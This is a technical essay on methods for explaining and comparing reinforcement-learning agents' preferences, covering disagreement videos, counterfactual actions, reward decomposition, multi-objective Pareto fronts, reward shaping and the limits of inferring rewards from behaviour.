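Amitai and Amir show the consequences on video instead of translating them into concepts. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, collects disagreement states using a method that Gajcin and colleagues later adapted. It then plays five clips in which two agents, drawn as coloured rectangles, start from the same position and then diverge. Each highway clip lasts 20 states, ten of them after the disagreement.

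Separate videos of the two agents would often be less informative. An earlier program, HIGHLIGHTS, picks states in which an agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than the alternatives. Two good agents will probably agree on which states those are and what to do in them, so their videos can look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

DISAGREEMENTS ranks the clips by the gap between the two outcomes' combined values, because agents can disagree about an action and still reach similar outcomes. For example, two drivers may each consider the other's action a mistake, overtake a vehicle on opposite sides, and end up in the same place a few steps later.

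The program treats differences in skill and differences in reward alike. Amitai and Amir used it for both the Frogger agents and the highway drivers, and the clips don't indicate which kind of difference they show. The ranking can also score a clear conflict of preferences at zero, as in the earlier example. All the highway drivers were rewarded for avoiding collisions, so a clip of one heading for a crash would probably rank above a clip of them making different trade-offs between speed and distance.

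A small change to the ranking would favour such conflicts. One could rank each disagreement by how much each agent favours its own outcome:

[V_A(o_A) − V_A(o_B)] + [V_B(o_B) − V_B(o_A)]

In the earlier example, each agent valued its own outcome 0.10 above the other's, so the score is 0.20 instead of zero. If both agents value A's outcome at 0.9 and B's at 0.3, the score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, whereas DISAGREEMENTS would score this pair 1.2 and show it near the top. Errors in the agents' Q-values would still affect the order.

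### Why a single forced action is often undone

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapts the paired videos to a single agent. Its program, COViz, contrasts the agent's best action with its second-best. In every state the agent visits, COViz forces the second-best action, lets the agent's policy resume, and records where the agent goes within seven steps. A summary shows the four pairs of paths whose last states differ most in value. All the values come from one agent, so the method avoids comparing Q-values between agents.

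Amitai and colleagues trained three highway drivers with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. For one driver, these rewards were 3, 1 and 8. Suppose this driver is in the right-most lane, each step there earns 8 points and each lane change earns 3, ignoring speed and discounting. Staying in the lane for two steps earns 16 points. If COViz forces the car out, it earns 3 points for the change, and its policy then steers it straight back for another 3 + 8, making 14 in total. After two steps the car is in the right-most lane on both paths, and the rest of the two videos will look nearly the same, because the forced action did not change the policy, which still favours that lane.

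This also explains why the forced paths were almost identical to the originals when Amitai and colleagues chose summary states by looking for large gaps between Q-values, where the decision appears to matter most. The Q-value of a rejected action is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy, so it already includes any reward lost in getting back on course. A large gap can simply mean that the detour loses a lot of reward, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to end it quickly. Comparing values several steps later, as COViz does, favours deviations that last.

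Some deviations cannot be reversed, such as a frog's hop in front of a car. The resulting video is clear, but any competent frog would avoid that hop, whatever its other preferences. How far two paths separate also depends on the agent's skill. A poor driver may fail to recover from a forced lane change, and the video would then make it look strongly committed to its original action. COViz videos therefore reflect ability as well as preference, even though they involve only one agent.

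Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions, which is roughly what van der Waa and colleagues' fading bonus already does. One could also choose foils for their quality. *What are my options?* (2025) explains agents through diverse alternatives that are all near-optimal, which would exclude foils like the frog's hop. But near-optimal alternatives have almost the same value under the agent's reward function, so a choice among them may reflect a habit more than an objective.

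### Splitting the reward before training

A video can show that a car slows down and ends up behind, but not whether it did so because of crashes, lanes or speed. A single Q-value doesn't show this either. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, addressed this by keeping the parts of the reward separate during training. The agent learns one Q-value for each component c and acts on their sum:

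Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent chose action a₁ over action a₂, one subtracts the component Q-values:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose that the merging car has the following values.

| Component | Slow down | Speed up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Lane | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Speed | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | +3 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the column of differences a reward difference explanation. It is hard to read when there are many components, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its main part is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 4 and safety alone contributes 6, so the car slows down for safety. Slowing down also has an advantage in lane position, but the car would have made the same choice without it.

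If the speed disadvantage were 6.5, safety alone would no longer outweigh it, and the smallest sufficient set would be safety and lane, which sum to 7. The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make every listed advantage necessary. To find them, one removes the smallest listed advantage and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds the remaining total. Here, removing lane leaves 6, which speed alone exceeds. With the original numbers, removing safety leaves nothing, so speed is again the critical disadvantage. The lane component has the same value in both cases, but the explanation includes it only in the second because the decision is closer.

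Reward decomposition comes closer to isolating preference than videos do, because it shows which parts of the reward determined the choice. However, each component Q-value combines how much reward the reward function assigns to something with how much of it the agent expects. A safety advantage of 6 points could mean a 0.6 percentage-point lower chance of a crash with a 1,000-point penalty, or a 6 percentage-point lower chance of a crash with a 100-point penalty. Two cars with very different crash penalties could therefore produce the same table, so comparing their preferences would also require knowing the penalties.

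The agent's expectations may also be wrong. If an undertrained car overestimates the danger of speeding up, its safety advantage looks as convincing as an accurate one. Decomposition makes such errors easier to locate, because researchers can compare how much of each component the agent predicts with how much it collects. Juozapaitis and colleagues made this comparison in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the exact component values.

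They found that the accuracy of the explanation depends heavily on the training rule. An older rule, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which other researchers had designed to speed up learning, updates each component towards

r_c + γ·max Q_c(s′, a′)

as though the agent would pursue that component alone from the next step onwards. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead used a rule called drQ, which first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state and then updates every component towards

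r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺)

All the components then describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges to the correct component values when the agent stores its values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its learning rate suitably. The proof does not cover neural networks, but their neural-network version also came very close to the correct values in Cliffworld.

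The HRA agent in Cliffworld reached the cell below a treasure and, instead of moving up to collect it, kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Collecting the treasure would have ended the episode at once. The gold value for moving right was calculated as if the agent would then fetch some gold, and the treasure value as if it would then fetch the treasure, so their sum included both rewards even though the agent collected neither. Someone who looked only at the component values might have concluded that the agent was passing up the treasure to get gold, when the cause was a flaw in its training.

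In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) nevertheless used HRA to train the driving and Pacman agents for their studies with human participants. They checked that the driving agents learned about as well as with an undivided reward, but Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned that HRA's component values can misdescribe an agent's behaviour even when the agent performs well. Amitai and colleagues also describe HRA as the architecture behind the reward bars they displayed next to COViz videos.

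The reward for a single item can be a poor guide to what an agent pursues. In the Pacman experiments, agents earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent trained on these values without modification concentrated on normal pills, the least valuable item, because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore judged each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values over several full games, and used those judgements as the correct answers that their explanations had to convey.

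In practice, someone must divide the reward into components before training begins. This is easy if the reward is already a sum. In the video game Dota 2, for example, one reward function adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. But an agent that learned from a single combined number has only one Q-value for each action, which can't be split into components afterwards. If the components are known, one could still run the trained agent many times and record how much of each it earns, but this would describe the results of its policy, not the predictions on which it based its choice.

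*Embedded Self Predictions* no longer requires the agent's preferences to be a simple sum of components, but a designer still has to choose features and build them into the agent before it learns. The agent predicts future totals of these features, and a neural network combines the predictions into preferences among actions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are reward components and the combination is a known weighted sum. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies the original formulas outside games and simulated driving, to several agents that adjust the encoding of extended-reality content.

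### Explaining a reward function that nobody wrote

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. The function is often a neural network, with no named components to compare. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) explains such a function with pairs of short trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Both start from the same state, and the explanation gives the average reward the function assigns to each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight receives +4 and a car that swerves receives +2, so a reader might guess that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane.

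Most possible pairs would teach a reader little, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two trajectories receive different rewards.
- **Proximity:** the trajectories are otherwise similar.
- **Sparsity:** the trajectories are short.
- **State importance:** the pair starts in a state where the agent's policy strongly favours some actions.
- **Realisticness:** the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, as the behaviour of an agent trained on that reward would.
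- **Diversity:** the pair differs from the pairs already shown.

The quality score is a weighted sum of the six. The main search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search to build the alternative one action at a time. At each step it tries random continuations and keeps the action whose continuations score best. It repeats the search from every state of the original trajectory and returns the best pair. A method that needs less computation deviates three times from the original and then lets the agent's policy continue until a random stopping point. The baseline picks a starting state and actions at random.

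| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations in a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. They trained an expert agent, recorded 1,000 demonstrations and inferred a reward function from them. A second neural network took the place of a human reader. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 pairs of trajectories to predict each trajectory's reward and the difference in reward within each pair. Wehner and colleagues measured how well its predictions correlated with the inferred reward function on 600 pairs not used in training.

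Tree search produced the most informative pairs and the random method by far the least informative, but no correlation exceeded 0.60. Even at 0.60, after 800 explanations, far more than a person would read, the network's predictions accounted for only 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples, that the features may have left out relevant information, or that the pairs may not have covered enough situations. The inferred reward function was also noisy and often scored apparently similar situations differently, which would make it hard to explain by any method.

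Giving more weight to validity improved the network's predictions most, whereas giving more weight to sparsity made little difference or slightly worsened them. But people can compare only a few features at once and may need shorter trajectories than a network does. The experiments compared ways of choosing pairs but did not test whether a reader learns more from pairs than from the same number of single trajectories with their rewards, so they provide no direct evidence that the contrast itself helps.

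This approach largely avoids confusing preference with ability, because a reward function gives a trajectory the same score whoever produced it. But it explains the reward function rather than the agent. The weak merging cars had the same reward functions as near-optimal ones, so the same explanations would apply to both. The pairs from tree search averaged fewer than three steps, which is usually too short to show an early sacrifice that leads to more reward later. To compare two agents with different learned rewards, one could score the same pairs with both functions and look for pairs whose trajectories the functions rank in opposite orders. Wehner and colleagues could not try this because they studied only one reward function.

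### What an agent looks at

Other methods explain a choice by the parts of an image that influenced it. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a network called VisionMask to produce a mask for each available action. Each mask scores every pixel between 0 and 1 by how much it contributes to that action.

VisionMask learns by showing the agent images that keep the pixels inside a mask and replace the rest with background. Training rewards a mask for the chosen action if the remaining pixels lead the agent to choose that action again, and rewards masks for other actions if their pixels lead the agent away from it. The pixels outside a mask should give the agent no clear preference among actions, and a penalty on size stops the masks from covering the whole image.

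Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask in five video games and a driving simulation. When the agent saw only the pixels selected for its chosen action, it made the same choice in 87.8% to 99.6% of test images, depending on the environment. VisionMask scored higher than all five competing methods in every environment, though only narrowly in the driving simulation (98.1% against 97.6% for the next best).

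These results show that the masks contain most of the information the agent needs to choose an action, but they don't show what the agent wants. A car rewarded for staying away from the other vehicle and a car rewarded for staying close to it both need to know where the vehicle is, so their masks could highlight the same pixels while one car slows down and the other speeds up. VisionMask contrasts actions, but it uses only the agent's responses to images, not its reward function. Its evidence would be the same for two agents that responded identically to every image, even if their training had rewarded different things. Zuo and colleagues leave it to later work to connect the masks to an agent's long-term goals and future rewards.

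A mask doesn't separate preference from ability either, since a competent car and a reckless one may both attend to the vehicle ahead. But masks can help rule out a mistaken account of a preference. Suppose a car merges behind another vehicle, and erasing that vehicle from the image never changes what the car does. Unless something else in the image reveals the vehicle's position, the car cannot be dropping back to keep its distance, even if the manoeuvre looks cautious.

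## Comparing many agents that weigh the same objectives differently

A designer may not know how cautious passengers want a merging car to be. One solution is to train many cars with different objective weights and let passengers choose among them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning does this by keeping the objectives separate and producing a set of agents, each with its own trade-off. The usual alternative is to add the objectives together into one reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues that this forces the system's developer, rather than the people affected, to make uncertain decisions about trade-offs before seeing their consequences.

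Such a set is also useful for studying explanations because the designer knows every agent's weights. Researchers can check whether agents with similar weights behave similarly, and whether a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in weights.

### Weights and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is a vector with one number for each objective, so the return is also a vector. A common way to train an agent is to give each objective a weight and maximise the weighted sum. Suppose that five merging cars earn the following returns, and that the weights on safety and progress add up to 1.

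| Car | Safety | Progress | Sum, safety weight 0.4 | Sum, safety weight 0.5 | Sum, safety weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | **7.6** |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | **7.0** | 7.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| D | 3 | 10 | **7.2** | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E, so nobody who cares only about safety and progress has a reason to choose E. No car dominates A, B, C or D, so their returns form the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

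D has the highest sum when the safety weight is below about 0.44, B has the highest from there to about 0.67, and A has the highest above that. Raising the safety weight from 0.45 to 0.65 therefore leaves B selected, while raising it from 0.44 to 0.45 replaces D with B and increases the safety return from 3 to 8. The merging cars with progress weights of 0 and 1, which both merged behind the other vehicle, fit this pattern. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, observe that the best policy can vary sharply with the weights, to a degree that depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. If one car were the best at both safety and progress, every choice of weights would select it.

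C is on the front, but no weights select it, because either B or D always has a higher weighted sum. Yet a passenger who requires a progress return of at least 7, and then wants as much safety as possible, would choose C. Someone who assumed that all preferences are weighted sums would wrongly attribute the choice of C to poor training.

### Twelve highway drivers

People choosing from a set of policies that weigh the same objectives differently usually see only the policies' returns. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, investigated whether policies with similar returns also behave similarly, and proposed grouping policies by both returns and behaviour. They believed theirs was the first attempt to explain a whole set of multi-objective policies.

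The main example is a highway driver with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. The experiment started from 1,000 evenly spaced combinations of weights. Each policy's returns were measured over five episodes, and removing the dominated policies left only 12. All 12 were good at avoiding collisions, which left a trade-off between speed and lane position.

To summarise each policy's behaviour, Osika and colleagues ran it 50 times and kept the five states with the largest gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. They then divided the 12 policies into groups twice, once by returns and once by these states. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. With two to six groups, the index ranged from −0.11 to 0.01.

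This suggests that the returns carried almost no information about behaviour, but the summary of behaviour is crude. It contains states but no actions, so two drivers who reach the same narrow gap can have identical summaries even if one brakes and the other accelerates. The distance between summaries also compares states by their position in the list, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would look different. A summary made of pure noise would also produce an index near zero.

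The videos are better evidence. Three of the fast drivers had similar returns, but two of them overtook quickly and flexibly while the third always stayed far behind the vehicle in front. A user choosing among the three by their returns could end up with either style. Osika and colleagues describe the third driver's overtaking as more cautious, but add that it could be dangerous on a real road. People who watch the video may therefore still disagree about whether this driver "prefers safety".

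Osika and colleagues grouped the policies with Pareto-Set Analysis, which searches for groupings that are compact and well separated in both returns and behaviour. It offers the user several groupings, some closer to returns and others to behaviour. For one compromise grouping of the highway drivers, the index was 0.49 against a grouping by returns and 0.18 against a grouping by behaviour.

In a lunar-lander task, the algorithm scored 2.45 on a measure of how well the groupings cover both criteria, while a standard method that used one criterion at a time scored 1.75. The two methods scored similarly in the other three tasks (1.73 and 1.66 in the highway task, for example). Osika and colleagues did not test whether the groupings help people choose, and named user studies as the critical next step.

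### Neighbours on the front that steer opposite ways

Two years later, Mone, Osika, Felten and colleagues returned to the problem in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a summary that covers whole trajectories, including the actions, and doesn't require access to Q-values. They illustrate the problem with Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Their Left-Right version has treasures on both sides of the starting point, so two policies can be next to each other on the Pareto front, with nearly the same treasure value and travel time, while one steers left and the other right.

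Neither objective measures which side of the map the submarine travels on. If the left half were hostile territory, the side would matter more to the submarine's owner than a small difference in travel time, but the Pareto front would not show the side.

The method first records 50 trajectories from each policy. A neural network called an encoder turns each trajectory into three numbers, and the average over the 50 trajectories represents the policy. The method then compares distances between policies on the front with distances between their averages.

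The encoder learns without rewards or human labels. During training it processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, which gives two slightly different results, z and z′. For these, the loss has the form

loss = −log [exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z″)/ρ)]

Here sim measures similarity, ρ is a constant, and the sum runs over results from the batch of trajectories. The loss is small when the two results for the same trajectory are similar and results for different trajectories are dissimilar. Further terms compare whole trajectories with their segments, and segments with each other.

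Averaging can hide differences. A submarine that goes left in half its trajectories and right in the other half could have much the same average as one that goes straight down. The policies in the grid examples are fixed routes, so they don't test this case.

#### Trustworthiness and continuity

Mone and colleagues use two scores to measure whether policies have the same neighbours on the front as they do in behaviour. Continuity falls when neighbours on the front behave differently. Trustworthiness falls when policies that behave alike are far apart on the front. Both have the form

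score = 1 − [2 / (N·k·(2N − 3k − 1))] · Σ (rank − k)

where N is the number of policies and k is how many nearest neighbours one considers for each. For continuity, the sum covers each policy's k nearest neighbours on the front that are not among its k nearest in behaviour, and "rank" is their position in order of behavioural distance. Trustworthiness swaps the front and the behaviour.

With five policies and k = 1, the fraction in front of the sum is 2/30. If one policy's nearest neighbour on the front is only its fourth nearest in behaviour, and the nearest neighbours of the other four match, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3 and continuity is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. If every policy's nearest neighbour on the front were its most distant in behaviour, continuity would be 0.

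Mone and colleagues used k = 2 and averaged over five training runs of the encoder. In the Smooth version of Deep Sea Treasure, the treasures lie along a single descending curve, so neighbours on the front should also follow similar routes. The last two tasks use simulated robots. The half-cheetah is rewarded for speed and low effort, and the hopper is rewarded for these and for jumping high.

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
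|---|---|---|
| Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth Deep Sea Treasure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Half-cheetah (80 policies) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper (160 policies) | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the Left-Right grid, the front was no better than chance at showing which policies behave alike, since both scores would average about 0.5 if behaviour had nothing to do with position on the front. A poor encoder does not seem to be the cause, because the scores were 0.57 and 0.50 when Mone and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple count of moves left, right and down.

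#### Individual pairs

Both scores are high for the robots, but an average over 160 policies can hide a few large exceptions. Mone and colleagues therefore ordered the policies along the front and plotted the distance in returns against the distance in behaviour for each consecutive pair. They flagged pairs that differed a lot in behaviour but little in returns.

In one such pair, hopper policies 50 and 51, the videos showed policy 50 lunging forward with large, abrupt actions, while policy 51 stayed more upright and moved more smoothly. Mone and colleagues saw similar contrasts in three other flagged pairs. In the half-cheetah pairs they picked out, the differences were hard to see. The encoder's distances for the half-cheetah ranged only from 0 to about 0.3. In the Smooth grid, where all consecutive policies should be equally far apart, its distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. If the two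 scales are roughly comparable, the half-cheetah distances could be mostly error.

The hopper's reward partly captures its style of movement, because one of the three objectives penalises large actions. That penalty may have little effect on a distance that combines all three returns. Before concluding that the reward omits something, one should check whether the combined distance hides a difference between the two policies on a single objective.

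Mone and colleagues state that the method can flag two policies that behave differently despite similar returns, but cannot determine whether the difference matters. For example, steering left is harmless if both halves of the sea are open, but serious if one is hostile. The returns and trajectories don't contain that information, so someone who knows how the agent will be used has to supply it.

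### Which behaviour serves which objective

A flag also doesn't show what a behaviour contributes to each objective. TREX, a method by Rajapakse and colleagues, addresses this by retraining copies of an agent with one group of behaviours missing. In one experiment, the agent controlled a half-cheetah and was rewarded for speed and for saving energy. Rajapakse and colleagues recorded 25 episodes at each of three weight settings, in overlapping segments of 20 steps. For comparison, they trained one copy on all the segments.

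With equal weights on speed and energy, there were three groups. The last column is the weighted sum of the two returns, assuming the weights apply to the returns as printed.

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 | 1,955 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) | 2,100 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) | 2,105 |
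| Without group 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) | 1,816 |

Removing group 0 made the robot faster and less economical, so this group's behaviour probably saves energy at the expense of speed. The recordings agree: in group 0 the robot takes smaller, slower hops than in the other two. (The paper's discussion section reverses the direction of this effect, but its table and its description of the recordings are consistent with each other.)

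To rank the groups, Rajapakse and colleagues calculate an attribution score that is high when the objectives move in opposite directions. Their printed formula uses the change in the first objective twice, which would make every score zero when the weights are equal. The half-cheetah scores match the plain difference between the two relative changes. For group 0, this is 0.340 + 0.148 = 0.488. For the other two robots in the study, most of the scores match

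|w₁·(relative change in objective 1) − w₂·(relative change in objective 2)|

Scores for different robots are therefore not comparable, although the returns are unaffected.

The weighted sums make it less certain that these groups show how the agent trades one objective for another. Without group 0 or group 1, the copy did 7% to 8% better under its own weights. An agent already making the best trade-off could not improve by losing some of its behaviours. Some of the slow hopping may therefore be a failure to optimise, reflecting ability more than preference. It could also come from a flaw in the copy, whose speed return was about 10% below that of the agent it imitates. Repeating the training several times would show how much of each change is due to chance, but the reported results give no range across repeated runs.

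A small change is also hard to interpret. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any one of the six groups changed neither return by more than 5%. The groups may have been unimportant, or the remaining five may have contained enough similar movement to replace the missing one.

When both returns fall, the recordings can help explain why. For a four-legged robot rewarded for distance in two directions, removing one group reduced the returns by 14% and 13%. Rajapakse and colleagues had warned that such a pattern might only indicate poor training data, but in this group the robot moved quickly along the diagonal, which serves both objectives.

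TREX would probably overlook the submarine's choice of side. If removing all the leftward segments led a copy to collect a similar treasure on the right in a similar time, neither return would change much, and the score would be close to zero. TREX measures behaviour by its effect on the stated objectives, so it is least sensitive to the differences that Mone and colleagues try to flag.

### Attributing a difference to the weights

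Knowing two agents' weights is not enough to explain why they behave differently. In the Left-Right grid, one submarine may end up further left than its neighbour, but saying that it *prefers* the left would be misleading if the reader took this to describe its objective. It goes left because a treasure with a suitable value and distance is there. If the designer mirrored the map and trained the submarines again with the same weights, they would all change sides.

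The weights may also not fully determine the behaviour. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that the relation between a policy's returns and its parameters is generally not unique. When several policies earn the same returns, the weights don't favour any of them, and randomness in training may determine which one is learned. Mone and colleagues calculated the best policies for the grids exactly, so chance cannot explain the submarines' behaviour. But the hopper's policies came from a single run of a learning algorithm that trains each policy for different weights, so policies 50 and 51 might differ because of their weights or because of chance.

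Training several hoppers with the same weights would help distinguish these explanations. If hoppers with identical weights differ in style as much as policies 50 and 51 do, we cannot attribute the difference between those two policies to the change in weights. Gajcin and colleagues included such a control when they compared merging cars trained on the same reward, and found thousands of disagreements between them. Neither Osika and colleagues nor Mone and colleagues reports a similar comparison.

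Someone who suspects that an objective is missing can add it and see how the behaviour changes. Lequen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a grid beside a cliff. The reference policy takes the shortest path, a preference for collecting a treasure leads to a second path, and a preference for staying away from cliffs leads to a third. An experiment like this can show that an added objective is enough to produce a certain path, but not that an agent already on that path was pursuing the objective. The submarines, for example, steer left and right without any reward for doing so.

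## What behaviour cannot show about an agent's reward

The comparisons described so far relied on a limited number of episodes and, in some cases, on inaccurate Q-values. Suppose instead that an observer knows exactly what a merging car does in every state, and how the road and the other vehicle respond to every action. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied what such an observer could infer, because they want to recover objectives from recorded behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), for example, suggest learning drivers' preferences for safety and speed from recordings of merges on freeway entry ramps.

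A reward function is identifiable if the available data rule out every other candidate. Behaviour rarely does this, even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if the remaining candidates all imply the preference one wants to explain, but often they don't.

### When the agent plans perfectly

Let's first assume that the car always takes the best action under its reward function. A reward function then fits the observed policy π if, in every state s and for every action a,

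Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where the Q-values assume that the car follows π afterwards. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because all its Q-values are zero. It therefore fits any behaviour at all, as Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recognised. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. This excludes zero, but it is a rule for choosing among candidates that all fit, and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

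If two reward functions fit an agent's behaviour, any positive mixture of them fits too, because for a fixed policy the Q-values of a weighted sum of rewards are the weighted sums of the separate Q-values. Suppose that either a penalty on closeness or a penalty on high speed would, on its own, make cautious driving optimal. Then weights of 10 on closeness and 1 on speed fit the driving, and so do weights of 1 and 10. The observer can't tell from the driving which penalty is larger, or whether the reward contains both.

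Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change with the same property. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states in which the episode has ended. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

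The agent now gains points for moving to a state with higher potential and loses them when it leaves. Designers add rewards like these to help agents learn faster, a practice called reward shaping.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, shows why the loss on leaving is necessary. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, the bicycle earns more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did circle its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potentials that rise by 3 at each step towards the goal, a step back loses 3 points, so a full circle earns no net bonus.

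We can find the effect on Q-values by adding up the extra rewards from a state s₀ onwards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, except the first. The return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, which gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, can alter the optimal policy in some environments.

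Watching the car learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The two behave identically throughout training under a broad range of rules for choosing actions. A difference in behaviour that seems to come from the reward could therefore come from the initial Q-values.

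### How shaping affects the ability filter

Gajcin and colleagues' filter uses Q-values as well as behaviour, and shaping affects its conditions differently. The confidence condition doesn't change, because subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state cancels out of the softmax:

e^(Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′) − Φ(s)) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

The state values do change. In the earlier invented disagreement that passed the filter, car A slowed down and car B sped up. Suppose A's designer had also shaped its reward, using a potential of 300 when the two vehicles are level and zero elsewhere. A's Q-values would still range from −1,000 to 1,000, because the highest and lowest occur in other states.

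| | A without shaping | A with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of slowing down | 604 | 304 |
| Q-value of each other action | 600 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Rescaled value of the disagreement state | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gap from B's value of 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

A drives exactly as before, but the gap now exceeds the threshold of 0.1 and the program discards the disagreement.

Shaping can also stop the value conditions from discarding anything. Klassen notes that if the potential of every state equals its optimal value, all the optimal state values become zero. If two designers did this, each car's best Q-value would be zero in every state, so both gaps would be zero too. Even a badly trained car would pass both value conditions if the potential equalled its learned values and its initial Q-values were lowered to match.

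None of this distorted the merging experiment, where every car had the same unshaped form of reward, but it would matter if the cars came from different developers. The check suggested earlier, which scores both branches with A's own reward and values, would still work because both branches start in the same state. Shaping lowers both totals by Φ of that state, so the difference between them stays the same.

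### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave each kind of evidence unchanged. Its results assume unlimited data and a known environment. The table gives four of these results.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
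|---|---|
| The Q-values of a known policy | Redistribution between possible next states |
| The action probabilities of a softmax agent | Redistribution and shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Redistribution, shaping, scaling, and anything else that keeps the same actions best |
| Recordings of a perfect agent | All of these, and most changes in states that the agent never visits |

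Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose that merging in front succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a crash. With 1,000 points for merging and −1,000 for crashing, the average reward is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800 points. With 900 points for merging and −100 for crashing, the average is still 800, so the Q-values are identical even though the crash penalty is a tenth as large.

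This freedom exists because Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state. It disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. It shrinks if the same penalty has to apply to every crash, since other manoeuvres carry different risks.

The second row describes an agent that chooses actions with probabilities given by the softmax of β times their values, so it sometimes takes worse ones. Such an agent can reveal more than a perfect one. If β is 1 and the car slows down 73% of the time and speeds up 27% of the time, the difference between the two Q-values is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. A perfect car would always slow down, whether the difference was 1 or 100. But this calculation requires knowing β. If β were 0.1, the same percentages would imply a difference of about 10.

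Skalse and colleagues assume that a perfect agent sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. This rules out zero reward for a car that drives consistently, because with zero reward all actions are tied and the car would try them all. A trained network usually picks one action even when several are tied, so the assumption may not hold for the merging cars.

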